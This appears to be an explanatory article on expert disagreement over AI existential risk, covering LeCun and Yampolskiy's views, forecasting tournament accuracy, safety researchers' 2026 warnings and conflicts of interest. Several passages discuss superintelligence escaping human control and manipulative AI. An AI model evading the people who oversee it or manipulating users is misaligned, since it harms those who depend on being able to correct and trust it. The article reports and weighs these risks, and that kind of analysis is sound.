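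Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, agree about what AI can do now and both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they expect different futures. LeCun expects gradual progress. He thinks each person's AI assistant will block manipulative AI much as a filter blocks spam, and that breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy expects superintelligence to be uncontrollable. He compares permanent control of it to a perpetual motion machine, since extremely complex software would have to run for a century or more without a single bug, while the system modified itself, and people would get no second chance after a failure.

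Koçak and colleagues found the same pattern across the whole debate about existential risk. The two camps differ mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about what would cause what, and much less in their values or their view of current facts. Time should settle some of these disagreements, such as how quickly AI will improve. It's harder to see how anyone could test whether people would recover from losing control to a superintelligence, since a direct test would require losing control to one.

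Values matter more in the debate about who would gain. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether a few people will end up with the gains and whether displaced workers will adapt without government help. Evidence could in principle answer both questions. They also disagree about whether a change that is good on average justifies policies to help those who lose from it, which no measurement can settle.

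These results should be read with caution because podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and in 76% of the arguments the models had to fill in at least one unstated premise. Two people did check the results for thirty of the speakers.

### How good the forecasts have been

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on short-term questions about politics and economics. The experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the superforecasters at about 0.4%. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. The experts gave about a 9% chance, and the superforecasters about 2%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from two companies did so in July 2025.

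The institute now regularly questions a standing panel of experts. In 2026 it said that recent test results suggested the panel's median member was substantially underestimating progress. This member already expects faster change than the public does, but much slower change than the heads of the leading AI companies do. By contrast, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of mostly junior AI professionals whose median forecasts for five tests related to AI research were nearly all close to the results. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

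Cautious forecasts have been more accurate about AI's practical effects. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. A decade later, hospitals still can't hire enough radiologists. In Hong and colleagues' biology trial, far fewer novices succeeded with AI than the researchers had planned for. The institute's panel expects generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030. That forecast will test the panel's judgement about adoption better than forecasts of mathematics competition results can.

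Even these checks depend on wording. As a discussion under *Introducing LEAP* explains, the experts predicted what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030. The panel's first report presented their answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would give the same answer as one who saw a 23% chance that everyone would. The institute corrected the report after a blogger, titotal, pointed out the error.

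A good record of forecasting results on mathematics tests is weak evidence that someone can forecast extinction. The institute found no clear link between how accurate people were on short-term questions and how worried they were about AI in the long run. We can check a weather forecaster's 10% forecasts by counting how often it rains on those days, but AI will have only one long-run outcome. If humanity survives, someone who put the risk of extinction at 1% will have given survival a 99% chance, and someone who put it at 25% will have given survival a 75% chance, so the first forecast will look only about 1.3 times as good as the second. Surveys can measure how far informed people agree and whether their views are changing, but not the true probability of something that has never happened.

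### Warnings and interests

In late 2026 several well-known safety researchers became much more alarmed. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill a great many people or somebody would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls this timing an outlier even among people who share his fears. It also notes that the community is small (Christiano is married to Cotra, who investigated the Hugging Face attack) and that the most influential new evidence was METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic. Warnings from people who are reacting to the same report are not independent of each other.

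That November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that what people did over the next year would matter a great deal. He warned that humanity could lose control of self-improving AI, and urged the whole industry to leave its "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with much of this but objected that Wang hadn't said that Meta would slow down or that governments should force it to, according to Common Dreams. Wang runs Meta's Superintelligence Labs, so investors could also read his warning as a promise about its product, though that doesn't make him wrong and he may well be sincere.

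In a series of video interviews with twelve current and former staff of leading AI companies, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the nonprofit that made the videos admits that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented. Sceptics can have financial interests too. LeCun, who thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence, has founded a company to develop an alternative.

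The best-known call for a ban on developing superintelligence is a short statement that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Most of its signatories don't run AI companies. They include Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The ban would stay in place until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". AI Impacts' latest results are nowhere near a consensus. The signatories didn't specify how much agreement would be enough, or which scientists would have to agree.
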